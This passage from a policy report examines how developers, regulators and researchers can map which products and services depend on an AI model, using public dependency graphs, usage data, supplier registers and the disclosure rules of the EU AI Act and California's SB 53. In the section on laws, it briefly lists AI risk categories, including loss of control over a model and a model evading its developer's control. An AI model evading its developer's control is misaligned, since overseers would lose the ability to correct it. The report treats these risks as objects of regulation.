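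The 80.1% somewhat overstates the problem, because the count starts again each month. If one article reports a partnership in March and another reports it in June, the partnership counts as two ties with one document each. Even so, a planner shouldn't treat a hospital as a dependent based on one vendor's press release. A sensible planner would ask the hospital, or at least find a second source that doesn't just repeat the first.

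Old documents can also make the data outdated. The tree of OpenAI's customers describes Microsoft as having exclusive access to OpenAI's technology, although an April 2026 article in the same dataset calls the partnership "transactional, not exclusive". The status label records the relationship as it stood when the document was published. Companies like to announce that they have adopted a model but seldom announce that they have stopped using it, so the dataset will tend to accumulate relationships that have ended.

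### What the searches leave out

The searches were in English, with San Francisco as the location, so they will find a multinational's press release more easily than a Polish hospital's procurement notice or a Japanese bank's annual report. A regulator in Warsaw who used the map to judge how many local services rely on American models could easily conclude that few do, because the documents showing otherwise are in Polish.

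Private deals are a bigger gap. Companies keep some contracts secret, most firms have no reason to announce an internal tool, and a software vendor may prefer customers not to know whose model it resells. The public record is also skewed, because companies announce pilot projects with famous partners right away but probably leave out many routine uses that a business would struggle to do without.

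The choice of starting points makes indirect dependents especially hard to find. Microsoft, Amazon and Snowflake are among the 36 organisations, so the software searched for their deals directly and found many of their customers. It did not search for the customers of companies outside the list. The invented support platform would be outside the list, so its 200 clients would appear only if an article about one of the 36 mentioned them. A map that included the platform but none of its clients would contain 1 of the developer's 201 descendants.

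Cen and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say that other researchers can add starting points by changing the search settings. For a study of one forthcoming model, it would make sense to add the developer's known resellers and largest partners, and to search in the languages of the countries where they sell.

### Family trees of open-weight models

Downloadable models are easier to trace, because people who modify one often publish the result and name the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, using the tags on each model's page to link it to its parent. A derived model could be a version with further training, a compressed copy that runs on cheaper hardware, a small add-on, or a merger of several models.

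IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 children, 13 were compressed copies and five were trained further. Only two of the 18 had children, so the other 128 descendants came through those two models. If IBM found a fault in Granite and wanted to warn the people who had built on it, the makers of those two models would be the first to contact. IBM could hardly have predicted before release which two models those would be.

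Information gets lost as models are adapted. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's documentation is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models have documentation containing the words "automatically generated" or a similar phrase. In 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, the child had a different licence, usually a less restrictive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to pass on the terms as well. When a derived model's licence changes, the new one most often has no such conditions, which may breach the original agreement. A developer that publishes a list of permitted uses therefore can't assume that people working with models two generations down will see it.

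A family tree records only models, so it doesn't show which products run on them. The most downloaded model in the study detects explicit images, and Laufer and colleagues can only suggest that people may use it for content moderation. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, but Kimi's family tree wouldn't include Composer 2 unless Cursor published the modified weights with the right tag.

Download figures roughly indicate which branches people use. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads from Hugging Face go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original, which suggests that most use stays close to the developer's released model. However, download counts are a poor measure of deployment, because a company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated test can download the same files every night.

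### Tracing a model's ancestors

*Model Maps* traces finished models upstream to the sources that went into them. The researchers built the maps by hand from technical reports and sorted each dependency into one of 13 kinds. Across the 15 families of models, they recorded 1,161 sources and 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps from the finished model.

These chains can surprise even the people who built the model. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, avoided using Meta's Llama directly in one part of their work because of its licence. But they used a set of prompts that drew on an earlier collection of mathematics problems, some of which Llama 3.1 had rewritten. The OLMo 3 map has 681 nodes and the GPT-4 map has only 38, mainly because OpenAI disclosed so little. A small map may therefore reflect only a lack of disclosure.

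*Model Maps* distinguishes between static and dynamic dependencies, which helps in judging what a withdrawal would do. A dependency is static if the maker used the source once, for instance to generate training data. It is dynamic if the finished model relies on the source in real time, for instance to screen its answers before users see them. (This differs from the earlier use of "dynamic" for products like Cursor, where software chooses between models as it runs.) If the source disappeared, a model with a static dependency would keep working, as xAI's distilled models would without OpenAI's, but a model with a dynamic dependency could fail at once.

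Most of the dependencies in the larger maps concern training data, so they are probably static. Fourteen of the 15 model families relied on a closed model somewhere in their ancestry, often one of OpenAI's. A short list of dynamic dependencies would be more useful than the full map for planning a withdrawal, but static dependencies matter just as much for tracing an inherited fault. For example, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 repeated falsehoods that Claude 3 had produced, because text from the older model had accidentally got into the training data.

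These maps don't cover products, so someone who wants to know which products depend on a model could combine the two kinds of map, using one to identify other models that contain traces of it and the other to find the companies that supply those models. The combined map would have the gaps of both.

### Using a map before a release

Maps built from public sources record deals that companies have announced and models that people have already published. They can help predict who will depend on a new model, mainly because many of its users will be customers of the previous one.

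Suppose a researcher had tried on September 2, 2026, the day before Astra's release, to predict who would use it. The article about IBM's deal, then three weeks old, named GPT-5.6, so the researcher could reasonably have guessed that IBM would want the next model too. The tie between OpenAI and Google Cloud would have been misleading because, according to its launch post, OpenAI offered Astra through Microsoft and Amazon but not Google. The researcher would not have found Cognition's plans for Devin, which were still private.

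The rows that Cen and colleagues label "proposed" come closest to a public record of planned uses, but the count of 852 descendants excludes them. A researcher preparing for a release could start with those rows, then add recent provision, partnerships and one-sided dependencies that involve the developer's models. The list would be short enough to check by hand. The researcher would need the companies' own records to find out which uses are critical and how long they would take to replace.

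Use of the previous model should best predict use of the new one for products that switch automatically, such as those that call an alias. The prediction will be least reliable when the new model can do something its predecessor couldn't. For example, studying a model that couldn't run always-on agents reliably would not have revealed who the customers for those agents would be. A cheaper model might also attract thousands of small businesses that had never used its predecessor, and few of them would publicly announce that they were using it.

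None of the five analyses by Cen and colleagues tests how well a developer's existing customers predict the customers of a new model. A researcher could test this fairly easily by listing the organisations with ties to OpenAI at the end of August 2026, listing those that later documents link to Astra, and counting how many appear on both lists. The dataset runs to the end of October, so it already covers the first eight weeks after the release.

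## Mapping downstream use from company records and official registers

A developer can predict many of a new model's users from its own records, because it already bills the previous model's customers. Those records include private deals that would never appear in a public dependency graph, but they become less useful with each company between the developer and the user. Customers also keep records, and some must show a government which technology suppliers they rely on.

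### What a developer's own records contain

Contracts name the customer, set a price and usually state how much notice each side must give. A large customer that wants extra capacity or access to a restricted model may also have to describe its product. Small customers can often sign up by accepting the standard terms and entering a card number. If the developer asks how they plan to use the model, the answer soon goes out of date, because a company that signed up to summarise documents has no reason to update its answer when it starts using the model to assess loans.

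Traffic is better evidence because the developer can see which model names an account calls, how many requests it sends and at what hours. Twelve requests on a Tuesday afternoon could be an experiment, but 40,000 an hour through the night suggest that the customer is running a product. But the developer can't tell from traffic whether the customer has a fallback.

To learn what the requests are for, the developer has to examine their content. It can have an AI system sort a sample of conversations into categories so that no employee needs to read them. But it can't review past conversations from customers who have arranged for it not to keep them, and those customers probably include some of the hospitals and banks whose use matters most.

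Pratt and Tanjaya suggest that the companies that run applications may be well placed to collect usage information, and that model developers may be well placed to combine and share it. They also found that privacy restrictions, contracts and competitive concerns can stop application companies from passing this information to model developers.

### Anthropic's usage study

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a new edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude. Earlier editions each drew on seven days of conversations, but for this one the company sampled conversations every day. Classifiers labelled each conversation by its purpose, the kind of work involved and what Claude produced. In the January edition, Anthropic said it gets such labels by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts.

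Some of the results would help plan a release or a withdrawal. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, so early April would be a bad time to retire a model that people use for tax returns. Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but 10% of conversations in its chat app and Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks. A fault in a new Opus model would therefore affect a much larger share of coding sessions than of those conversations.

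People also delegate the same task differently in different products. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decided for itself, Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. The classifiers' labels suggest that about two thirds of this gap came from people handing over more of the work on the same kinds of task. A developer that knows only the task could easily overestimate how much supervision the model will have.

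Anthropic also linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 people, sampling up to 20 sessions from each and excluding anyone with fewer than five. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic says this is because managers use Claude for other things. A developer that inferred its users' jobs from their conversations would miss most of these managers. It could misjudge sectors in the same way, for example if a hospital's staff mostly asked for help with spreadsheets.

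The study has larger gaps for anyone trying to identify dependent services. Anthropic counts conversations, not organisations or products, so a thousand conversations could come from one clinic or from a thousand curious people. The survey reached users of Anthropic's own apps, so it missed people who use Claude only through another company's product. To protect privacy, Anthropic also merged occupations with few respondents in one part of its analysis. This is sensible, but doing the same in a study of deployments would hide small, critical deployments.

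Use is also shifting to channels where the developer knows less about the user. In the March edition, Anthropic reported that coding tasks were continuing to move from its chat app to automated work through the API. The company describes its direct API traffic as mostly business use, and those businesses may be serving customers of their own.

### Why billing records hide the platform's clients

In the invented example, the developer bills the support platform but not the platform's 200 clients. If the platform attaches an identifier to each client's requests, the developer can count the clients and see which send the most requests, but it can't tell from a code such as "client 118" that the client is a pharmacy.

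Sampling conversations could reveal that, if the sample is large enough. Suppose the platform accounts for one in every 10,000 of the developer's conversations, and all its clients are equally busy. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about 100 from the platform. Pharmacies are 3 of the 200 clients, or 1.5%, so the chance that none of the 100 conversations came from a pharmacy is

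0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

If the developer instead drew 1,000 conversations from the platform's account alone, it could expect about 15 from pharmacies and would almost certainly find some. Sampling each large account separately is therefore much better for finding rare uses than sampling all traffic together. It is also more intrusive, because the developer would be examining one customer's business, including what people ask about their prescriptions. The platform could reasonably object, and it could tell the developer in a few minutes whether pharmacies use it.

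If the platform bought the model through a cloud reseller, the developer would see even less. It would bill the reseller, perhaps in a single sum for thousands of customers, and might not even know the platform's name. The contract between them, which outsiders usually can't read, determines what the reseller tells the developer about customers. If the reseller also runs the model on its own machines and keeps the logs, the developer has no conversations to sample.

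Anthropic's published API figures cover only traffic sent directly to Anthropic, so they appear to leave out customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If a hospital group moved its account from Anthropic to Amazon, its use would disappear from the figures although nothing had changed for its patients. Large organisations may well prefer to buy from a cloud company they already have a contract with, so the missing traffic could include many critical services.

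### Records that customers keep

Buyers can also record their dependence on a model, whether they bought it directly or as part of another product. A software bill of materials lists a product's components. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. Chinese regulators register certain public applications that call a model its provider has already filed with the government.

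| | AI bill of materials | DORA register | China's application registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The software's maker | Financial firms in the EU | Providers of certain AI services to the public |
| What identifies the model | Its name and version, or the outside service that supplies it | Nothing; the entry identifies the supplier | Details of the filed service, which the application has to display |
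| Subcontractors | Those the maker knows about and lists | Those behind critical or important functions | Not covered; registration concerns direct calls to a filed model |
| Updates | Ideally with each new version of the software | Regular review and prompt correction | New totals about every two months |
| Who can read it | Whoever the maker gives it to | The firm and its supervisors | Regulators; users can see the notice in the product |

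### Bills of materials

Software makers have used bills of materials for years to find out whether a product contains a component with a known security flaw. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets. The maker of a product that contains a downloaded model can list the model's name, its version and a digital fingerprint, which customers can use to check that nobody has altered the model file.

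If a product uses a model that runs on someone else's servers, the product's maker can list the model in CycloneDX as an outside service, with the provider's name and the address that receives the requests. The maker could easily leave it out by mistake, because software that scans the product's files won't necessarily find a model that isn't among them.

Even a careful list may not show which model a product is running. If the product calls an alias such as OpenAI's `chat-latest`, its maker may list only the alias, and the entry will still look correct after OpenAI points the alias to a different model. The maker should record the fixed version where there is one, and otherwise state that the model can change.

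A bill of materials would have helped contractors who had to look for Claude after the supply-chain-risk designation, but it covers only software and doesn't show whether a function could continue without the model. A customer would need to add that information separately.

### The EU's register of financial technology suppliers

The European Commission set out the templates for the DORA register in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024). Banks, insurers, trading venues, crowdfunding services and other firms use them to record every contract for information and communication technology. Supervisors use these records to monitor firms and to decide each year which suppliers are critical to the financial system.

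The full templates, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, identify a supplier by a standard code, which prevents confusion between similar names, but they have no field for a model. A firm also has to choose one of 19 types of service, none of which is AI. One bank might classify a model's API as a cloud platform and another as software or data analysis, so a supervisor couldn't find every use of AI by searching for a category. Firms may add their own information, and the model's name would be useful.

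The register covers subcontractors much better. Suppose the invented platform signs a bank as its 201st client and buys the model through a cloud reseller. If the service supports a critical function, such as answering customers whose cards have been stolen, the bank records the platform as rank 1, the reseller as rank 2 and the model's developer as rank 3. The bank also records who receives each service, so a supervisor can follow the chain and search for the developer's identification code across many banks.

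If the assistant only gives out branch opening hours, the bank has to record the platform but not the reseller or the developer. Firms list outside subcontractors only where a disruption would impair the security or continuity of a service that supports a critical or important function, with an exception for services they buy through another company in their own group. This rule saves a lot of work and still captures the most important deployments, but it depends on each bank's own judgement of what is critical.

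For critical functions, the bank reports most of the facts about dependence that a planner needs. It rates its reliance on the service from "not significant" to full reliance, which means a disruption would immediately cause severe and lasting damage. It also reports how easily it could replace the supplier, whether it has identified an alternative, whether it has an exit plan, and how many days' notice each side must give.

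No field records how long it would take to switch suppliers. The closest is the recovery time objective, which is how many hours the bank allows itself to restore a function. A bank that hasn't set an objective enters 0, which readers could mistake for instant recovery. Firms also choose one of four grades for how easily a supplier can be replaced, but each firm defines the grades itself, so "highly complex" could mean a month at one bank and a year at another.

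These assessments also seem to focus on the direct supplier. Ten banks could use ten support platforms and rate each "easily substitutable", even if all ten ran on the same model. A supervisor could use the ranks to discover this shared dependence, which no single bank could detect.

The register isn't designed to track model releases. If a supplier moves a bank's service to a new model, the supplier's name and code stay the same, so the bank may have nothing to update. Firms have to review their entries regularly and correct errors promptly, but the European authorities' yearly assessment could easily rely on data collected months before a release. The regulation describes the register as a tool for firms and supervisors, so a developer can't use it to look up the firms that depend on it indirectly.

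### China's registration of applications

China has separate procedures for AI models and the applications built on them. According to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau, a provider files a model through the provincial internet regulator, which forwards the filing to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A company whose service directly calls a filed model, through an API or otherwise, registers the application instead. Both procedures cover services for the Chinese public that could influence opinion or mobilise people.

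Local regulators handle most of the registration, according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, a commercial guide. A registered application gets a launch number and must display details of the relevant filed or registered service in a prominent place or on its product page. If those details include the model's filing number, anyone can match the application to its model. DataGuidance's *China*, a notice from April 2024, reported that the regulator's public list of filed models gave each model's name, number, territory and filing organisation.

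The DORA register lacks this link between a product and a model. A researcher could collect the notices from product pages and count how many registered applications call each model. But an application's maker can identify only a model that somebody has already filed, so the notices would cover applications that depend on existing models, not the planned uses of the next one.

The register also probably omits most products that call a model. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, counted 796 filed services and only 481 registered applications by February 28, 2026. That is fewer than one registered application per filed service, while developers of popular models typically have many business customers each. Some unregistered products may be evading the rules, but many probably don't need to register, such as a factory's internal tool or a shop's delivery assistant.

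The totals appear about every two months. On May 13, the regulator announced 49 new registrations for March and April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. AppInChina's count had reached 598 by June 30, 163 more than the 435 that MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported for the end of 2025. This is close to the pace of the previous year, when local regulators registered 330.

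The definition best fits services that depend directly on the model. A shop that gets its assistant from the hypothetical platform calls the platform, which calls the model. Even if the platform registered, a list of registered applications might not include its 200 clients.

### Joining the two views before a release

A developer could start its map by listing the accounts that called the previous model in the last three months, grouped by organisation. This doesn't require reading any conversations, so it takes little effort and raises few privacy concerns. The developer should mark the accounts that call an alias, since their products will switch to the new model automatically.

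Financial supervisors could identify dependents that the developer can't see by searching banks' registers for the developer's identification code at every rank of the supply chain. They shouldn't give the developer the banks' names, because a bank's choice of suppliers is confidential and might be useful to the developer's sales team. Totals would be enough, for example that 11 banks rely on the developer for critical functions and four have no exit plan.

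The developer then adds the partners that have signed up for the new model. The sales staff know who they are, and their plans may not show up in past traffic. If a contract forbids disclosure, the developer can report "one hospital group, name withheld" and ask the customer for permission to say more. In new contracts, it can include a clause that allows confidential reports to a regulator, which takes very little effort to add.

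Then the developer should ask its large intermediaries, including cloud resellers, how many clients they serve in each sector. Intermediaries have good reason to withhold client names, because the developer could approach those clients directly. Counts are less sensitive, but the common privacy rule of hiding any number below five would remove the invented platform's three pharmacies. Reporting a range such as "1 to 5" would hide the exact number but still let the regulator see that the platform serves pharmacies.

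Adding up platforms' client counts double-counts businesses that use more than one platform. If one platform has 200 clients, another has 120, and 30 businesses use both, the total is 290, not 320. The developer can't correct this without the clients' names, but a regulator that received the client lists in confidence could. An error of that size doesn't matter for most decisions.

Cost limits how many intermediaries the developer can question in detail. If it had 400 and the largest 20 carried 80% of the resold traffic, it would make sense to send the full set of questions only to those 20. A small intermediary might still supply a water company, so the developer should ask the other 380 only whether they serve any hospital, utility, payment system or emergency service. Resellers would need to pass that question on to customers that also resell the model, and the answers will get less reliable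 at each step.

The last step is to find the clients with long replacement times. The developer can ask each large intermediary how many clients would need more than two weeks to switch to another model. The invented platform could answer "50" from its own records, because it knows which clients have connected the assistant to their order systems. The platform could then contact those clients itself. The developer and the regulator would need only the number and a contact at the platform, so neither would hold a list of businesses that would struggle without the model.

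Supplier registers and bills of materials don't cover people who depend on a model by pasting their work into a chat app. The developer can reach these people through its own app, as Anthropic did for its survey. That survey's published results cover jobs, skills and expectations, but a developer could use the same method to ask people how long they could keep working without the model.

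## What laws require and what developers publish

Before releasing a model, a developer could learn a fair amount about its downstream use by questioning resellers and its largest customers. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires the developer to share this information with anyone, and similar frameworks in New York and Illinois probably don't either. The EU comes closest, because companies that follow its code of practice have to tell the regulator how they expect people to use the model. Developers publish more names than these laws require, but usually in advertising that leaves out most of what a regulator or a hospital would want to know.

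### The annexes to the AI Act

The AI Act sets basic duties for general-purpose models and further duties for those that could pose "systemic risk", meaning serious harm that could spread widely through the EU. The current threshold for the further duties is 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or calculations, used to train the model, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Frontier models are normally well above it.

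The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, including by demanding information and ordering recalls. OpenAI released Astra a month after that. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

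Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists what a developer must document for the regulator, the AI Office, and Annex XII lists what it must give to downstream developers. Both cover the tasks the model is meant to perform, the type and nature of the systems it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the release date and the methods of distribution. Annex XII also covers how the model interacts with outside hardware and software. A developer could document all of this before it had any customers.

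For models with systemic risk, Annex XI of the EU AI Act also requires a description of how software components feed into each other. Under the code of practice, this means describing how the model is integrated into AI systems, which is much more useful for tracing what depends on the model. But the developer has to describe only the integrations it knows about, and only if the AI Office asks.

The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII to decide whether a model below the compute threshold should still be classified as posing systemic risk. Two of these criteria concern reach. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which is presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. The other is the number of registered end users. Neither requires a developer to forecast who will use its next model.

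The business-user criterion also leaves indirect users in doubt. Suppose a developer supplies 50 platforms like the invented one, each with 200 different EU businesses as clients. If only businesses registered with the developer count, the model has 50 business users. If the platforms' clients count too, it has

50 + 50 × 200 = 10,050

The word "registered" suggests the lower number, so a model that more than 10,000 businesses rely on could fall far short of the presumption.

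That matters little for a frontier model, which exceeds the computing threshold anyway. The code's safety chapter also handles the problem better. In the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, it lists the numbers of business users and end users among possible sources of systemic risk, and expressly counts people who use a system containing the model.

### The Model Documentation Form

Companies that follow the code can use a standard form to meet the requirements of Annex XII and the basic part of Annex XI. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each entry for up to three recipients: the AI Office, the national authorities that supervise AI systems, and downstream developers. These are the entries closest to downstream use:

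| Entry | What the developer provides | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution channels in use | "A list of the methods of distribution" in the EU, with the level of access each one gives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distribution channels on offer | The methods by which downstream developers can get the model | No | No | Yes |
| Intended uses | "the uses that are intended by the provider", or the uses it restricts or prohibits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
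| Types of system | The "type and nature of AI systems" the model can go into, or should not go into | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means for integration | The instructions, infrastructure and tools needed to build the model into a system | No | No | Yes |
| Model dependencies | Any existing models that the developer modified to make this one | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer could complete the form properly without stating any planned use, because the entries for intended uses and types of system let it describe either what the model is for or what it is not for. For example, it could write only that customers must not use the model for surveillance or put it in autonomous vehicles. It may also enter "N/A" under intended uses if the model's licence makes both descriptions impossible.

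The entry for distribution channels is more concrete, with examples that include business software suites, APIs, programming environments, apps or firmware for particular devices, and open-source repositories. For Astra, OpenAI could have listed ChatGPT, its API, Azure and AWS. It might also have had to mention coding tools such as Devin, since a programming environment counts as a method of distribution. But because the form covers methods, OpenAI could probably have written "programming environments" without naming Cognition.

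The form has an entry for "model dependencies", but it covers the older models from which the developer made the new one. No entry covers the names or number of companies that will depend on the new model, what they let it do, or how long they would need to replace it.

For the invented support platform, the developer might enter "customer support", "conversational assistants" and "API". Those answers would be the same if the platform had two clients instead of 200. They also wouldn't show that 50 clients let the model cancel orders and pay refunds, or that three are pharmacies.

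The timing also limits the form's value. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a developer must have the information ready when it places the model on the market. The document stays in the developer's files until the AI Office requests it, so regulators won't learn of an upcoming integration from it before then. The AI Office must give a legal basis and purpose for its request and may ask only for the items it strictly needs. National authorities have to go through the AI Office.

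Downstream developers are better placed, because the form directs model developers to give them the part meant for them without waiting for a request. A company that needs the information should probably still ask, because the transparency chapter requires model developers to publish contact details for requests, and the Future of Life Institute describes the documentation as available on request.

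If a downstream developer needs more information to integrate the model or comply with the Act, the model developer normally has up to 14 days to provide it. A company that asks on release day could wait two weeks for an answer while its product, if it calls an automatically updated alias, is already running on the new model. The chapter doesn't entitle the company to an answer before release.

Free and open-source models that meet certain conditions are also exempt from these duties, unless they pose systemic risk. A small open-weight model with thousands of dependents could therefore have no form.

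### What the AI Office receives before release

The Model Report is a better source, because the developer has to send it to the AI Office without being asked. It is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, though the full version can sometimes follow shortly after. It covers past and expected use and the developer's assumptions about integration. It also describes each version of the model that will be available and how safeguards differ between versions, which would help an official compare versions such as a public model and a less restricted one for approved security firms.

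The code doesn't specify how detailed the description of expected use must be, so "coding, research and customer support" might satisfy it. A developer should give more detail where a planned use affects the risk, because the code ties the level of detail to the size of the risk. The code lists access to physical systems, including critical infrastructure, as a possible source of systemic risk, so a plan to let the model control equipment at a power station belongs in the report.

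It is less clear whether the risks developers must assess include the failure of a clinic's appointment system. Developers must always assess four risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, such as dangers to critical sectors. A failure at one clinic is not systemic, but a simultaneous failure at a thousand might be, and the developer would have to know about most of those clinics to recognise the danger.

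The AI Office also gets some information earlier. A developer must approve its safety framework, which sets out how it assesses and limits risk, at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. It must give the AI Office access within five business days of approval, so the office should normally have the framework about a week before release. The framework describes the company's procedures rather than the new model's customers. When the company later reviews whether those procedures are adequate, it must consider how it expects people to use its models over the next 12 months. A list of planned integrations would fit naturally in that review, though the code doesn't require one.

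After release, the code requires a developer that runs its model in its own app to monitor the model there. But for other companies' products, the developer can choose from suggested methods, such as collecting user feedback and watching public forums and software repositories. These methods might reveal a popular coding tool but would probably miss a tool that helps a dozen operators run a treatment plant.

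Incident reports could reveal some of these hidden dependents, but only after an incident. If a model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must send a first report within two days of learning of the model's involvement. A developer that doesn't know the plant uses its model may take weeks to learn this, and the two days begin only then. The code also requires developers to tell downstream developers and users how to report serious incidents, which should shorten the delay.

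The public sees very little of this. CSET criticises the code for requiring companies to publish summaries only under limited conditions, which it says significantly reduces outside scrutiny. The transparency chapter only encourages companies to consider publishing their documentation.

By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies assessed in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* had signed the code in full, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI had signed part of it, and five companies, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had signed none. A company that sells models in the EU without signing must still follow the AI Act, but it can propose its own way to comply. The AI Office might then receive a document with no section on expected use, which would make it harder to compare developers' plans.

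### California, New York and Illinois

California put more emphasis on publication. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that under SB 53 the state relies on frontier developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. The aim is partly to collect evidence for later laws.

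SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report includes the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

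Of the information SB 53 requires developers to publish, intended use is again the closest to planned products. Developers don't have to publish the types of system a model can go into, the expected number of users or the names of dependent services. But the report SB 53 requires is public on release day, while most of what the EU collects stays with the AI Office.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk explains much of the gap. It covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A sudden withdrawal of a model that stopped 200 support desks would not qualify, however long the disruption lasted.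 Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but these cover use by their own staff, not by customers.

A law on downstream use could borrow two features of SB 53. Developers can meet its publication duty with a system card instead of a separate document. If they remove trade secrets, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secret. Readers can then tell whether an answer is missing because the developer withheld it as a trade secret.

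According to Singer and colleagues, California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act, effective January 1, 2027) and Illinois (SB 315). Laws built on California's design probably share its gap, because that design is about how a developer manages its own risks. A state could add a question about dependents, but it would have to go beyond California's design to do so.

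Here are the same questions put to the EU's rules and SB 53:

| Question | AI Act annexes | Documentation form | Model Report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned products? | Intended tasks only | Intended or restricted uses | Expected use, with no set level of detail | Intended uses only |
| Types of integration? | Yes | Yes, or types to avoid | Assumptions about integration | No |
| Named dependents? | No | No | No | No |
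| Expected reach? | No forecast; current users can affect a model's classification | No | Users are a source of risk to consider; no set figure | No |
| When? | When the model goes on the market | When the model goes on the market | By the market date, with a possible delay | Before or at deployment |
| Who receives it? | AI Office on request; downstream developers | The same, and national authorities on request | AI Office | The public |

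Unlike China's registration of applications, none of these rules connects a named product to a named model. A regulator in the EU or California who wanted a list of the products and services that depend on a model would have to ask for it separately. The EU's AI Office could probably request one if it needed the names to assess a systemic risk, because a developer that follows the code has to supply additional information that the office needs for its work.

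### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index found

Developers can publish more than the law requires. Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, has measured how much they publish. Its first edition found that every company it assessed was opaque about its models' downstream impact.

For the December 2025 edition, the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven of the 13 wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

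Twelve of the indicators concern use after release, in two groups. The seven "impact" indicators cover:

- the five main products of the developer's own that use the model;
- the monthly users of those products;
- the five main outside products that use it;
- the five largest business users;
- the five largest government contracts;
- the split between consumer and business use;
- an assessment of the model's benefits.

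The five "usage data" indicators cover which channels give the developer usage data, how much people use the model, what they use it for, where they are, and how long the developer keeps their data. The companies met 29% of the impact indicators and 25% of the usage indicators on average:

| Company | Impact, out of 7 | Usage data, out of 5 | Overall, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 6 | 4 | 95 |
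| Writer | 6 | 5 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 5 | 1 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 3 | 46 |
| Google | 2 | 0 | 41 |
| Amazon | 0 | 1 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 31 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Mistral | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Midjourney | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 14 |

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs account for 17 of the 26 impact points awarded. The other ten companies, which include the developers of nearly all the best-known frontier models, average 0.9 points out of seven (13%). The three leaders sell mainly to businesses, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that such customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. That is plausible, but Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and got no impact points.

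A developer can score highly without naming its customers. Only three of the seven impact indicators concern outside products, business customers or government contracts. The researchers also award a point if a developer admits it lacks the information and names the party that has it. They generally do the same if a contract forbids disclosure and the developer is clear about that obligation.

This rule probably explains why Writer met all five usage indicators even though the researchers found that no company had published detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. According to the researchers, IBM and Writer disclosed that they lack key information from the companies that deploy their models. That disclosure is useful because a regulator can then ask the deployers instead, but it doesn't identify any dependents.

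By contrast, all 13 companies publish which uses they permit and prohibit. They met 69% of the indicators on acceptable use policies and 69% of those on release practices. A business can easily find out what a developer allows its customers to do, but usually not what those customers actually do. This isn't surprising, since lawyers need the rules to enforce contracts, and a customer list would be useful to competitors.

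Some developers gave reasons for withholding information. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with a standard reply about protecting competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google said, among other things, that it is hard to measure which distribution channels and downstream effects matter most. That is some reason not to report on indirect users, but much less reason not to list Google's own five main products.

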